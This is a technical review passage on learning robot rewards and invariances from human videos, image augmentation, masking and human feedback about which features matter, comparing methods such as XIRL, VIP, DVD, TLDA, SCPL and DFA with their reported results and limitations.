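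XIRL also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that needed people to pair human and robot frames. For a harder case, the researchers filmed nine combinations of hands and tools, including ski gloves, tweezers and lobster-claw costume hands, moving five pens into one cup and then another. In one example, a hand that left the pens in the first cup got roughly half the reward of a hand that moved them to the second. The researchers didn't train a real robot with any of these rewards.

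### One reward for many tasks

TCN and XIRL need a new encoder for each task. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) instead trained a single encoder for many tasks. They used Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos from around the world. The user specifies a task with a goal image, which is a picture of the desired result.

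Their method, VIP, treats the distance between two embeddings as a value function. For a goal image g, the value of an image o is V(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖. During training, VIP takes a stretch of video, treats its last frame as the goal, and pretends that the person received a reward r of −1 at every step before reaching it. With o₁ as the first frame, and o and o′ as two consecutive frames, the loss is

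−(1 − γ) E[V(o₁)] + log E[exp(−(r + γV(o′) − V(o)))].

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second pushes each frame away until its distance from the goal is at least 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance. With γ at 0.98, a frame should be about 2.96 from the goal if the next one is 2 away. Together, the terms make distance measure roughly how many steps remain. (The paper's final formula, written in distances, reverses the signs of both distances in the second term, which would teach the opposite. The version here follows from the paper's own derivation.)

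The robot's reward at each step is how much its distance to the goal image has decreased. VIP's training videos contained no robots, so every robot it scores has a body it was not trained on.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each from three camera positions. A planning program tried many sequences of actions and chose those with the highest reward. With VIP's rewards, the program solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it searched more widely. A wider search often lowered success with other encoders, including R3M, which was trained on Ego4D videos with written descriptions. This happened because the program found actions that scored well without making progress. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, also did worse than VIP in the standard tests.

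VIP still failed on most tasks, and its usefulness depended partly on the camera. For eight of the 12 tasks, there was at least one camera position from which its reward closely followed a hand-designed reward. Each camera had its own goal image, which showed the robot as well as the objects, so VIP never had to compare a human hand with a gripper, or one viewpoint with another.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used VIP to decide which parts of about 20 demonstrations to copy most closely. Average success over four tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a towel, was 85%, compared with 38% using R3M's rewards and 33% when copying every step equally. The gap is large, though each figure comes from only ten trials per task. The reward was used here to pick out good steps in demonstrations, which gives a robot less chance to exploit mistakes in the reward than free exploration does.

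More recent general-purpose reward models often use a large vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate how far the task in a video has progressed based on a written instruction, so they don't need a goal image from the robot's own camera. A designer could test whether such a model ignores the body and the camera by filming the same event from several angles, or having different hands and grippers produce the same result, and checking that the scores agree. The designer would also need videos with different results, because a model that gave every video the same score would pass the first check.

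### Asking whether two videos show the same task

A reward can also come from a classifier that compares whole videos. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, call theirs DVD, for domain-agnostic video discriminator. It takes two videos and outputs a score R between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same task. For a video d, another video d′ of the same task and a video d″ of a different one, the loss is

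−log R(d, d′) − log(1 − R(d, d″)).

If the matching pair scores 0.9 and the other pair scores 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The human videos come from Something-Something-V2, a collection of about 220,000 clips with labels such as "Closing something". DVD also trains on robot demonstrations. Each training video has a 50% chance of being a robot demonstration, so DVD often has to recognize that a hand and a gripper are doing the same thing.

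To carry out a task, the robot receives one video of a person doing it. A second network predicts what the camera would show after various sequences of actions, and DVD scores each prediction against the human video. The robot carries out the sequence whose prediction scores highest.

In simulation, Chen, Nair and Finn tested a robot arm in scenes with new colours, then with new colours and a new viewpoint, and then with the objects rearranged as well. Adding human videos raised the average success rate by about 20 percentage points over training on robot videos alone. The network that predicted images had trained in each new scene, so the result supports only the reward's robustness to changed surroundings. It doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the viewpoint never changed without the colours also changing.

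They also tested DVD on tasks left out of its training to compare videos. These tasks weren't entirely new, because its pretrained video encoder had already seen the whole of Something-Something-V2. Success rose from 33% with robot videos alone to 55% with videos of nine human tasks added, while random actions succeeded 20% of the time. Success at turning a tap rose from 1% to 53%, but success at closing a drawer fell from 67% to 58%. The version without human videos seems to have moved to the same part of the scene whatever the demonstration showed, which happened to work for the drawer.

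On a real robot in front of an unfamiliar toy kitchen, DVD trained with human videos of six tasks closed a door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left in 14 of 20. Without human videos, it succeeded 5 and 6 times, respectively. More human tasks didn't always help, since with twelve it succeeded 10 and 9 times. The same robot had supplied the training demonstrations, so these trials didn't test a new body.

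### Painting a different robot into the picture

Image augmentation can also change the body or viewpoint directly, if the image-editing program is good enough. A simulator can render a scene from a randomly placed camera, but showing a recorded video from a new viewpoint requires a generative model.

*RoVi-Aug* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the robot arm shown in demonstrations with a different one. One network finds the arm in each frame, and a second generates the new arm with its gripper in the same position. A third fills in the background behind the old arm, and the method then pastes in the new one with randomly varied brightness. Another model can redraw the scene as if the camera had moved by up to 25 cm sideways or 10 cm vertically.

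The table shows how often a policy succeeded when its demonstrations came from one type of arm and the test used another, with the camera in the same place. Each success rate is an average over five tasks, with ten attempts per task.

| Method | Success on the other arm |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 8% |
| Mirage | 74% |
| Painting in the new arm | 76% |
| Painting it in without varying brightness | 50% |

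Mirage, an earlier method, leaves the policy unchanged and edits the robot's camera images while it is working to show the arm from training. It needs precise models of the robots and accurate camera calibration, and it can handle only small changes in camera position. RoVi-Aug avoids these limits because it edits images before training. Chen, Xu and colleagues report that combining both kinds of painting let policies work on the other arm from significantly different camera angles.

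These policies were trained on many pictures of the new arm, though on no demonstrations from it, so a designer has to know in advance which robot will do the task. TCN has a similar limit because its encoder was trained on footage of the robot's own arm. XIRL, however, worked on bodies that were absent from its encoder's training data.

RoVi-Aug trains policies, not rewards, and keeps each demonstration's original actions. Those actions are correct only if the same movement works for both robots, so Chen, Xu and colleagues assume that the grippers are similar in shape and function. If the program painted a suction cup over a two-fingered gripper, the recorded action would no longer suit the gripper in the picture. Painting in a different robot could also help train a reward, since the reward should stay the same when the body changes. But the edited pictures would have to preserve everything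 that matters about the result, including whether the glass is broken.

### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every video shows the task completed. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, studied what happens when some videos don't. In XIRL's sweeping task, they added random actions to trained agents' behavior, so that some videos ended with all three blocks in the zone and others with fewer or none. They trained the rewards on 600 videos of three bodies, then used these rewards to train the medium stick.

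With these videos, the agent trained with XIRL didn't get a single block near the zone. The researchers had supplied correct goal images separately, so a faulty goal can't explain this. They suspect the problem is how XIRL matches frames. Cycle-consistency pushes the end of a failed video to match the end of a successful one, so the encoder learns to place both close to the goal. In their example of a failed attempt, XIRL's reward still rose sharply at the end.

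They compared three ways of using human feedback:

- **X-RLHF** fits a reward to 5,000 comparisons between videos, including comparisons between different bodies.
- **XIRL-Buckets** has people rate each video, sorts the videos into groups of similar quality, and applies XIRL's loss only within a group.
- **XTriplets** has people rank three videos at a time, and trains the encoder to place the best one closer to the second-best than the second-best is to the worst.

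Feedback helped only in some forms. X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets both worked much better than plain XIRL on the same videos, with X-RLHF slightly ahead, but XTriplets performed poorly despite using far more feedback than the other two. The best agent came from XIRL trained only on successful videos, and it outperformed an agent trained on the true reward.

This apparent win for the purely designed objective required somebody or something to remove the failed videos first. In XIRL's own experiments, a program did this using the true reward. In a home, a person would have to judge which videos show the task done properly. Mattson and colleagues didn't test the simplest use of such judgements, which would be to discard the poorly rated videos and run ordinary XIRL on the rest.

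XIRL-Buckets needs about 600 ratings, while X-RLHF needs 5,000 comparisons. However, all the feedback in the experiment came from a program that used the true reward, not from people. The program sorted the videos into 18 quality levels, much finer than the five-point scale the researchers suggest for people. Real ratings would contain mistakes, and nobody has shown how well the method tolerates them.

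Ranking accuracy again predicted the agent's success poorly, as it did for Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. On new videos of the medium stick, plain XIRL trained on the mixed videos ranked 75% of pairs correctly and XIRL-Buckets only 71%, yet XIRL-Buckets produced a far better agent. X-RLHF had the highest accuracy, at 85%, but its agents tried to sweep up as many blocks as possible in one push, and its reward gave them little incentive to continue after the second block.

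### What these rewards leave out

Each method makes certain images or videos count as equivalent, and the reward tends to lose whatever distinguishes them.

| Method | What it treats as equivalent | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | Simultaneous frames from two cameras | Details that only one camera can see |
| XIRL | Frames at the same stage of a task, whatever the body | The grip, the hand used and the pace |
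| VIP | Any two routes between the same start and finish | Steps that leave no visible trace |
| DVD | Videos with the same activity label | Anything the label doesn't mention, such as gentleness |
| RoVi-Aug | The same scene with another robot or camera | Differences in how two grippers hold an object |

VIP's entry follows from its reward, which is the decrease in distance to the goal image at each step. If the distances during an episode are 5, 3, 4 and 0, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The intermediate distances cancel out, so without discounting the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes.

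Suppose a person wipes a clean-looking counter with disinfectant before preparing food. The counter looks the same before and after, so VIP gives the robot no reward for wiping it. XIRL could even discourage the wiping, because each extra time step spent away from the goal lowers the total reward. TCN would be more likely to preserve the wiping, since it compares the robot with the person throughout the video. But it also makes the robot copy the person's timing, including pauses that don't matter.

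Which hand the robot uses is usually a nuisance feature, but it matters when one hand has just touched raw chicken and the robot is about to pick up salad. Pace matters when the robot carries a full bowl of soup, and the type of grip matters when it hands someone a knife. A reward that ignores these features is excessively invariant, even if it correctly ignores the shape of the hand.

Colour can disappear too, because XIRL trains its encoder on randomly recoloured frames and converts about a fifth of the videos to grayscale.

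Contact force is a more basic problem because an ordinary camera doesn't measure it. A gentle grip and a dangerously tight one can look identical on a rigid glass until it breaks. The broken glass would be visible, though a hairline crack might not be. But XIRL's training videos show only successes, so nothing in its training ensures that a broken glass gets a low reward.

Human ratings can't fully solve this. A person watching in the room might rate one attempt lower than another because they heard the glass creak. But if the videos of both attempts look the same, a reward computed only from images must be the same for both. Sermanet and colleagues suggest extending their method to sound and touch, which would supply some of the missing information.

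For fragile objects, a designer could also fit the gripper with a force sensor and subtract a penalty from the video reward whenever the force exceeds a limit. The human video wouldn't show the right limit, so someone would have to measure or supply it.

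## Can an algorithm choose what the agent should ignore?

An algorithm can choose what an agent should ignore if it has a criterion for which features matter. Researchers have tried using the agent's return, the pixels its policy or critic relies on, which parts of the scene move, and a language model's answer to a question about the task. Any of these criteria can lead the algorithm to train the agent to ignore something important.

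### Choosing an augmentation by its results

UCB-DrAC, an algorithm by Raileanu and colleagues, chooses among eight image transformations by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The problem is named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each transformation corresponds to a machine, and the agent's return after an update that used the transformation corresponds to the payout.

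Before update t, the program picks the transformation f with the highest value of

Q_t(f) + c √(log t / N_t(f)).

Q_t(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, not the critic's Q-value. N_t(f) is the number of times the program has picked f, and c is 0.1. The second term is a bonus for transformations it has rarely tried. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and 80 of the first 100 updates used crops and five used colour jitter. If crops average 0.60 and colour jitter 0.55, the bonuses are about 0.02 and 0.10, so the program picks colour jitter next. The average excludes older returns because the agent keeps improving, so they are a poor guide to what helps now.

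The table gives average test scores over the 16 Procgen games, scaled so that plain PPO scores 100. The other rows use DrAC, which penalizes the agent when altering an image changes its output.

| How the program gets its transformation | Test score |
|---|---|
| No augmentation (PPO) | 100 |
| Learns a new transformation from scratch | 101.2 |
| Picks one at random before each update | 103.4 |
| Uses a second neural network that learns to pick | 105.3 |
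| Uses crops for every game | 132.7 |
| Uses the best one for each game | 138.1 |
| Uses the bandit | 139.7 |

The bandit did as well as the best fixed choice, even though it used only training returns and the researchers had used the test levels to find that choice. Choosing well matters, since random picks lost nearly all the benefit. But a designer who always used crops would have got most of the benefit, and the seven-point gap between crops and the bandit is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. The random program also keeps switching transformations, so its score may not show what a designer would get from sticking with a poor one.

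The best transformation can be hard to guess from how a game looks. Ninja and Jumper look similar, but colour jitter worked best on Ninja and random convolution worked best on Jumper. The bandit can also be slow to find the best one. On Dodgeball it settled on crops early, but on Ninja it needed 15 million of the 25 million training steps, because the transformations had similar effects at first.

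A high return doesn't prove that a transformation is optimality-invariant. Raileanu and colleagues found that flipping the image worked best on BossFight, although they warn that flips confuse left and right.

Selecting transformations by return also requires a correct reward. Suppose the owner wants the red mug but the learned reward gives any mug a score of 1. Recolouring the mugs then doesn't reduce the agent's return, and if it speeds up learning, the bandit will select it more often. Even a correct reward may not be enough. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, an agent that ignores coins still earns full return, so the bandit won't learn to avoid a transformation that hides them.

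### Invariances that pay off only after training

A useful invariance may not help an agent until its surroundings change. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen games with a single background, then tested them on others. With PPO's scores set to 100, using random convolution throughout training with DrAC raised the score on new backgrounds to 186. But it lowered the training score to 88, so an algorithm that selects augmentations by training return would have rejected random convolution.

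Ko and Ok's alternative, ExDA, begins after reinforcement learning has finished. It trains the network to reproduce the finished agent's outputs on both ordinary and altered images. Without the ordinary images, the network could become invariant by giving the same response to everything. With random convolution, ExDA scored 211 on new backgrounds and 98 on the training levels. This extra stage used 0.5 million steps of experience, compared with 25 million for the methods that augment throughout training.

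Augmenting only at the start of training didn't work as well. On Chaser, the agent's responses to ordinary and cropped images became less similar again once the cropping stopped. Crops also helped the agent learn Chaser, so using them throughout training worked best on that game.

To handle both cases, Ko and Ok combined a bandit with ExDA. Unlike UCB-DrAC, their bandit can also choose no augmentation, and it usually did so on the game Heist. After training, ExDA applies all the augmentations. On Chaser, this second stage raised the score on new backgrounds from 1.08 to 3.18 and left the score on new levels almost unchanged.

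The second stage applies every augmentation on the designer's list instead of using return to choose among them, so the finished agent learns any mistaken assumption in that list.

### Protecting the pixels that the policy reacts to

Instead of choosing a transformation for the whole image, an algorithm can choose where to apply it. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, do this with a method called TLDA, for task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation. (A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input.) For each training image o, TLDA works as follows:

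1. Blur a small region around pixel (i, j) to get a new image oᵢⱼ.
2. Measure how strongly the policy reacts: Kᵢⱼ = D(π(·|oᵢⱼ), π(·|o)) / d(oᵢⱼ, o), where D is the distance between the two sets of action probabilities and d is the distance between the images.
3. Repeat this across the image and calculate the average K.
4. Apply a strong augmentation, such as random convolution, but restore the original pixels wherever K is at or above the average.

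In practice, Yuan and colleagues test every fifth pixel to save time.

On simulated control tasks with random colours or video backgrounds, TLDA beat DrQ, SODA and SVEA in seven of ten comparisons. The largest gains came on a task in which a robot arm reaches for a brick. When the platform's colours changed, TLDA scored 89, SVEA 24 and DrQ about 1. In a driving simulator with unfamiliar weather, TLDA did better than SVEA but still poorly, reaching the 100-metre mark in 8% to 18% of attempts, compared with 1% to 9% for SVEA. Restoring random patches instead of sensitive ones hurt performance on some tasks, which suggests that TLDA's choice of pixels matters.

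But K measures what the policy uses, which may be a proxy. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent would probably react more strongly to a blurred end wall than to a blurred coin. TLDA would then preserve the wall and alter the coin, making the coin a less reliable sign of reward. Nobody has tested this, but TLDA has no step that could detect the mistake.

Comparing each region with the average causes another problem. Suppose K is 0.9 for the mug, 0.2 for the gripper, and 0.02 each for the wall and the window. The average is 0.285, so TLDA alters the gripper even though the policy reacts to it ten times as strongly as to the wall.

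### Masks that the critic shapes

Later methods use the critic to find the important pixels. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their method, SCPL, keeps a fixed share of the most influential pixels and blacks out the rest to make a masked image ŝ. It then adds the penalty

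(Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))²

to the critic's loss. If the critic gives 0.9 for the full image and 0.6 for the masked one, the penalty is 0.09. The critic can reduce it by relying only on the pixels that remain. SCPL does the same for augmented images. It also penalizes the policy for acting differently on ordinary and augmented images, and trains the encoder to help predict the reward and the next state.

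The table shows the average scores Sun and colleagues report on five control tasks with video backgrounds. SGQN is an earlier method that also uses the critic's gradients, and MaDi learns a mask from the reward.

| Method | What identifies the important pixels | Easier videos | Harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | Nothing | 848 | 467 |
| TLDA | The policy's reactions | 830 | 331 |
| MaDi | A mask network trained on reward | 839 | 632 |
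| SGQN | The critic's gradients | 906 | 747 |
| SCPL | The critic's gradients | 930 | 853 |

TLDA did worse than SVEA here, especially on the harder videos, so its good results in Yuan and colleagues' tests don't carry over to every kind of change. TLDA may have done worse because it leaves part of every training image unaltered, which gives the agent less practice with heavy disturbance.

With its critic training alone, SCPL scored 733 on the harder videos. SVEA also trains its critic on ordinary and augmented images but scored 467, so the masks probably account for much of the gain. Adding the policy penalty raised SCPL's score to 819, and predicting rewards and states raised it to 853. In unfamiliar weather, SCPL drove 69% farther than the best earlier method.

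All of these tests changed the appearance of the scene but kept the goal the same. If the critic has learned a proxy for the goal, SCPL's penalty could strengthen it. Langosco and colleagues' critic assigned value to the end of the level rather than the coin, so masking would probably keep the wall and black out the coin. The penalty would then train the critic to estimate value without the coin.

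The designer also has to decide how many pixels to keep. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeGuV* that SGQN usually masks 95% to 98% of the image and is sensitive to the exact figure. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work let the share vary.

DeGuV avoids a fixed share by training a separate network to make the mask. This network receives a depth image and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. DeGuV multiplies the colour image by these numbers, so a 0 blacks out a pixel and a 1 leaves it unchanged. Repainting a wall doesn't change its distance from the camera, so the mask stays steady when colours change. In one example, DeGuV revealed 16% of the image in both an easy and a hard scene, while MaDi revealed 76% in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one.

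On four simulated robot tasks, DeGuV's average return was 311, compared with 200 for MaDi. Those averages include the training scenes, but DeGuV also kept 82.5% of its training return when the scenes changed, compared with 55.9% for the next best method. Some of this advantage may come from DeGuV's extra sensor, because the earlier methods make their masks from colour images. Pham and colleagues also ran DeGuV on a real robot arm and found that its masks resembled those in simulation, but they report no success rate.

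The critic's loss trains DeGuV's mask, so a pixel tends to stay visible if it helps predict the return. The mask therefore depends on the reward, as the bandit does, and can hide the coin if the wall predicts the return equally well. The mask network also relies on depth, and a red mark painted on a table has the same depth as the table around it, so the network can't find the mark if it moves.

### Treating whatever moves as relevant

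A mask can be learned without using the reward. In *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Yu assume that the important things move and the background stays still. Their method, VAI, takes two frames from a video and trains a network to rebuild the second from the first, using extra detail only at a few points it chooses. The network rebuilds the frame best when it places those points on moving objects. VAI turns the points into a mask, adds artificial distractions to the images and trains another network to recover the mask despite them. The policy then receives only the parts of the image that this second network leaves visible.

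This works well when the assumption holds. A simulated arm had to close a drawer on surfaces with seven different textures, only one of which it had trained on. It succeeded 82% of the time with VAI and 25% with plain SAC.

Much of the benefit depended on which distractions the designer chose. When the arm had to open the drawer instead, extracting the foreground without those distractions succeeded 18% of the time on wood, 13% on metal and 38% on fabric. Adding random colours, boxes and photographs to the background while training the mask network raised all three rates to at least 94%.

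Motion can also be a poor guide to what matters. In one task, an arm had to reach a target that stayed still throughout each episode, so VAI would have treated the target as background. Wang and colleagues fixed this by taking half of the frame pairs from different episodes, since the target moved between episodes. They could do this because they knew the target mattered. A kitchen stove never moves, even between episodes, so VAI could remove its red glow along with the wall. VAI also uses the same mask for every task in an environment, so it hides the same parts of the kitchen whether the owner asks the robot for a mug or asks if the stove is on.

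Masks are also limited because they select places in an image rather than features. A mug's shape, colour and material all occupy the same pixels. A mask that shows the mug shows all three, so it can't separate the shape the agent should use from the material it should ignore.

### Asking a language model

A language model can select features by name, which makes it possible to separate a mug's shape from its material. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, call their method LGA. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) describes its three steps:

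1. A captioning program turns the scene into a list of features, such as the type and colour of each object.
2. A language model receives the list and the instruction, and answers a question such as which features matter for throwing away the can.
3. The program builds a simplified state that contains only those features.

A policy then learns from a small number of demonstrations in these simplified states. Peng and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, LGA chose features similar to those human designers chose, in much less time. It also made policies more robust when irrelevant features appeared alongside relevant ones in training.

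That result suggests that a language model has an important advantage over the other methods because it has information from outside the agent's training data. If every mug in training is ceramic, neither the return nor the policy's reactions can show whether the robot should look for mugs or ceramic objects. A language model can infer from the words "get the mug" that the type of object matters, even if no demonstration separates type from material.

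*Masked IRL* (2025) applies the same approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. A language model uses the demonstrations and an instruction to mark the parts of the state that don't matter. An extra loss then trains the reward to be invariant to them. One way to build such a loss is to give the irrelevant parts new values and penalize any change in the reward, which amounts to augmentation where a language model chooses what to alter.

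The language model also uses the demonstrations to interpret vague instructions. If a person says "be careful" and always steers the robot's arm around a laptop, the model can infer that the instruction is probably about the laptop.

A wrong answer from the language model can do more harm in these methods than in ordinary augmentation. If the model wrongly judges a feature irrelevant, LGA removes it from the policy's input, and further training can't recover it. In *Masked IRL*, the mistake would become part of the reward, so the robot's measured return wouldn't reveal it. The language model also can't select a feature that the captioning program left out, such as a crack in an object listed only as "mug".

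Even with a complete list, the language model's answer reflects what people usually mean. LGA's agreement with human designers is good evidence that it captures common opinion, but a robot's owner may disagree with that opinion. A language model asked which features matter for getting a mug would probably leave out the material, since most people call a glass mug a mug. That answer is wrong for an owner who considers it a cup. Demonstrations could correct it if the owner passed over a glass mug to pick up a ceramic one, but not if the owner's kitchen had only ceramic mugs at the time.

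## How can people be asked what does not matter?

A language model can infer what most people mean by "mug", but only the owner knows whether a glass one counts. One way to find out is to ask the owner which features matter. Peng and colleagues tried this in a pilot study reported in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. Five people each watched a simulated robot arm fail at five tasks and picked the features relevant to each task from a list. None of them chose the right set more often than chance.

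Two of the five participants listed too many features. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, only the shapes of the two objects mattered, but they added the colours because they couldn't tell whether colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the target's colour and left out its shape. They saw a pan and didn't consider that the robot might later face a blue bowl.

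If a program augments whatever the person didn't list, leaving out a relevant feature is more dangerous than listing an irrelevant one. If the person left out the target's shape, for example, the program would vary the shape and keep the same movement, so the robot would learn to put things on any blue object. Listing an irrelevant colour only stops the program from varying it, and the robot may need more demonstrations to handle new colours.

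People can also give an answer that is right only for the scene they see. An owner who watches a robot carry mugs to the table may say that the mugs' material doesn't matter, without considering that it will matter when the robot puts one in the microwave.

### From a failed attempt to a question

Peng and colleagues' method, DFA, spares people the job of working out why the robot failed. A program looks for the cause, and the person only has to say whether it should matter. The loop works as follows:

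1. The robot tries the task in a new scene, and the person says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the person demonstrates the task once.
3. The program edits the starting scene in various ways, runs the policy in each edited scene, and finds the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the person did.
4. The program shows the person this successful run, called a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the edited feature should matter.
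5. If the person says no, the program copies the demonstration with other values of that feature, keeps the person's actions, and trains the policy to imitate them.

The loop repeats until the person is satisfied. In step 3, the program minimizes the number of features it changes, subject to

|aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t,

where aₜʰ is the person's action, aₜᶜᶠ is the policy's action in the edited scene, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose the robot crashes into a coffee table on its way to a glass mug. Removing the table doesn't make its actions match the demonstration, but changing the mug to ceramic does. Changing the mug and repainting the wall might work too, but that takes two edits, so the program shows the person the version with only the mug changed.

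The search shows what the policy reacts to, which may differ from what it should react to. An owner who considers the glass object a cup would see the same counterfactual as one who considers it a mug, but would say that the material matters, so the program would not vary the material.

Comparing actions step by step can make the search too strict. If the person steers around the left side of the table and the policy would have gone around the right, their actions may not match in any edited scene, even if the robot would succeed in several of them. Peng and colleagues note that a designer could compare whole trajectories instead.

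DFA also assumes that the designer has a list of features that might change and an image editor that can change each one. The list can be incomplete, but the program can't find a cause that isn't on it. Peng and colleagues tried every possible edit, which may not be practical in a cluttered home. The person's answer applies either to one value of a feature or to all its values, so an owner can't say that blue and green mugs are interchangeable but red ones are not.

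The benefit of asking grows with the number of features. One of the test environments, VIMA, has 29 shapes and 81 colours, so each object has 2,349 possible appearances and a scene with four objects has about 30 trillion combinations. If the person says that only the target's colour is irrelevant, the program needs at most 81 versions of the demonstration.

### What the study tested

Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people and gave each 12 tasks, for 240 responses. The tasks came from three simulated environments. In one, an agent moved to a coloured goal, and in another, it had to fetch a key and unlock a door first. In VIMA, a robot arm placed one object on another. Every task differed from training, for example through a new colour, an added distractor or a change that wasn't on the list of features. Participants said what they thought had caused the failure and whether it should matter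 for the goal they had been given.

Counterfactuals made people significantly better at finding the cause of the failure in all three environments. The improvement was largest in VIMA, which had by far the most features to choose from. Part of the improvement may come from having a second try. The paper describes a comparison between separate groups, but its procedure has participants answer after seeing only the failure and again after seeing the counterfactual.

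A larger study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. It randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Everyone watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game and chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. The 37 people in one group also saw generated images of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. They understood the failures significantly better than the 33 people who didn't see these images.

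Singh and colleagues generated the images with a network that predicts the previous state from the next one, so they didn't need a list of features to edit. But they had deliberately trained the agent in scenes where nothing was ever moved or removed, which probably made its expectations easier to show. Their participants only diagnosed failures and didn't judge whether the cause should have mattered.

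Peng and colleagues asked participants for that judgement. When the goal made the changed feature relevant, as in "go to the blue object", participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, DFA could have trained the robot to ignore something it needed. Participants answered differently when the same kind of feature was irrelevant, so they were paying attention to the goal. However, the researchers assigned the goals, so the 79% measures how well people apply a stated goal. People may be better or worse at judging what they want themselves.

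The researchers then fine-tuned policies with four sources of feedback:

- random augmentation of all the features, with no human feedback
- people's answers without counterfactuals
- people's answers with counterfactuals
- perfect feedback, which always identified the right feature.

More accurate feedback led to more efficient fine-tuning, with perfect feedback as the upper limit. The human feedback was partly simulated. The program augmented the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and otherwise picked a feature at random. The demonstrations on which the counterfactuals were based also came from a program instead of the participants.

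More importantly, this comparison covered only tasks where the changed feature was irrelevant. It measures how much a policy gains when people correctly identify an irrelevant feature, but not how much it loses when they wrongly dismiss a relevant one.

### Marking what matters

People can also point to what is relevant, and the program then treats everything else as a nuisance. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) do this with a method called EXPAND. A trainer watches replays of the agent, judges its actions as good or bad, and marks the parts of the image that matter for the decision. Software detects and tracks the objects, so in a driving game the trainer mainly has to deselect irrelevant cars and lanes.

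The program then makes several copies of each judged image, with the unmarked regions blurred to different degrees. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it adds no new information, whereas a black square might look like an object in the game. (The paper's printed formula blurs the marked regions instead, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.)

EXPAND turns each judgement into a loss on the agent's Q-values. If the trainer calls action a good, the loss is the gap between the agent's favourite action and a:

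L_A = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a).

If the trainer calls a bad and it is the agent's favourite, the loss is

L_A = Q(s, a) − (Q(s, a₂) − m),

where a₂ is the next-best action and m is a margin. Suppose the agent is approaching a stop sign and values accelerating at 0.7 and braking at 0.5. If the trainer calls braking good, the loss is 0.2. If the trainer calls accelerating bad and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.3. The agent trains on these judgements with both the ordinary and the blurred images.

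A further loss, L_I, penalizes the agent if blurring changes its Q-values. It is the average absolute difference between Q(s, a) and Q(f(s), a) over all actions and all blurred copies f(s). If blurring everything except the stop sign lowers the two values to 0.6 and 0.3, then L_I is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The total feedback loss is L_A + 0.1 L_I, and the agent also learns from the game's own reward.

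Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games: Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In most of the experiments, a program took the place of the human trainer. Its judgements came from an agent that had already learned the game, and it used hand-written rules to mark the relevant objects.

EXPAND needed 35% fewer samples to play the taxi game and Pong almost perfectly. On Enduro, a driving game, it reached a score of 60 in 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that learns from judgements alone, took 120,000 steps. Because the agent asks for feedback at regular intervals, it also needed fewer judgements. On Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND did no better than DQN-Feedback, which is the same method without the markings.

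The markings helped because of how EXPAND used them. When Guan and colleagues instead trained the agent's attention to match the marked regions, the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Blurring or cropping the whole image without using the markings didn't help either, and sometimes made the agent worse.

Human trainers took part only in the Enduro experiment, which ran each method three times with up to 30 minutes of feedback. They gave an average of 2,405 judgements without marking the images and 2,026 when they also marked them, about 16% fewer. This suggests that marking takes little extra effort, at least in a game where software can outline most of the objects. EXPAND, which uses the markings, still performed much better despite receiving fewer judgements.

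Overlooking something does more harm with EXPAND than with DFA, because DFA leaves a feature alone until someone says it is irrelevant, while EXPAND blurs anything the trainer didn't mark. An owner who marks the mug and the gripper but forgets the glowing stove would train the robot to ignore the glow. Markings, like learned masks, also can't separate a mug's shape from its material.

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrating a task attach physical markers to the objects that matter and describe what they are doing. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the demonstrations alone don't show whether the robot should reach for the cup or for a spot next to the bowl, but a marker on the cup does. The robot needs the markers only during training.

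When Dai and colleagues gave people the same amount of time to teach with each method, robots trained with CIVIL performed the task better.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

Some people may find it hard to name or point to the features they care about. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. If someone picks two movements in which the robot's elbow was in different places, the elbow's position probably doesn't matter to them.

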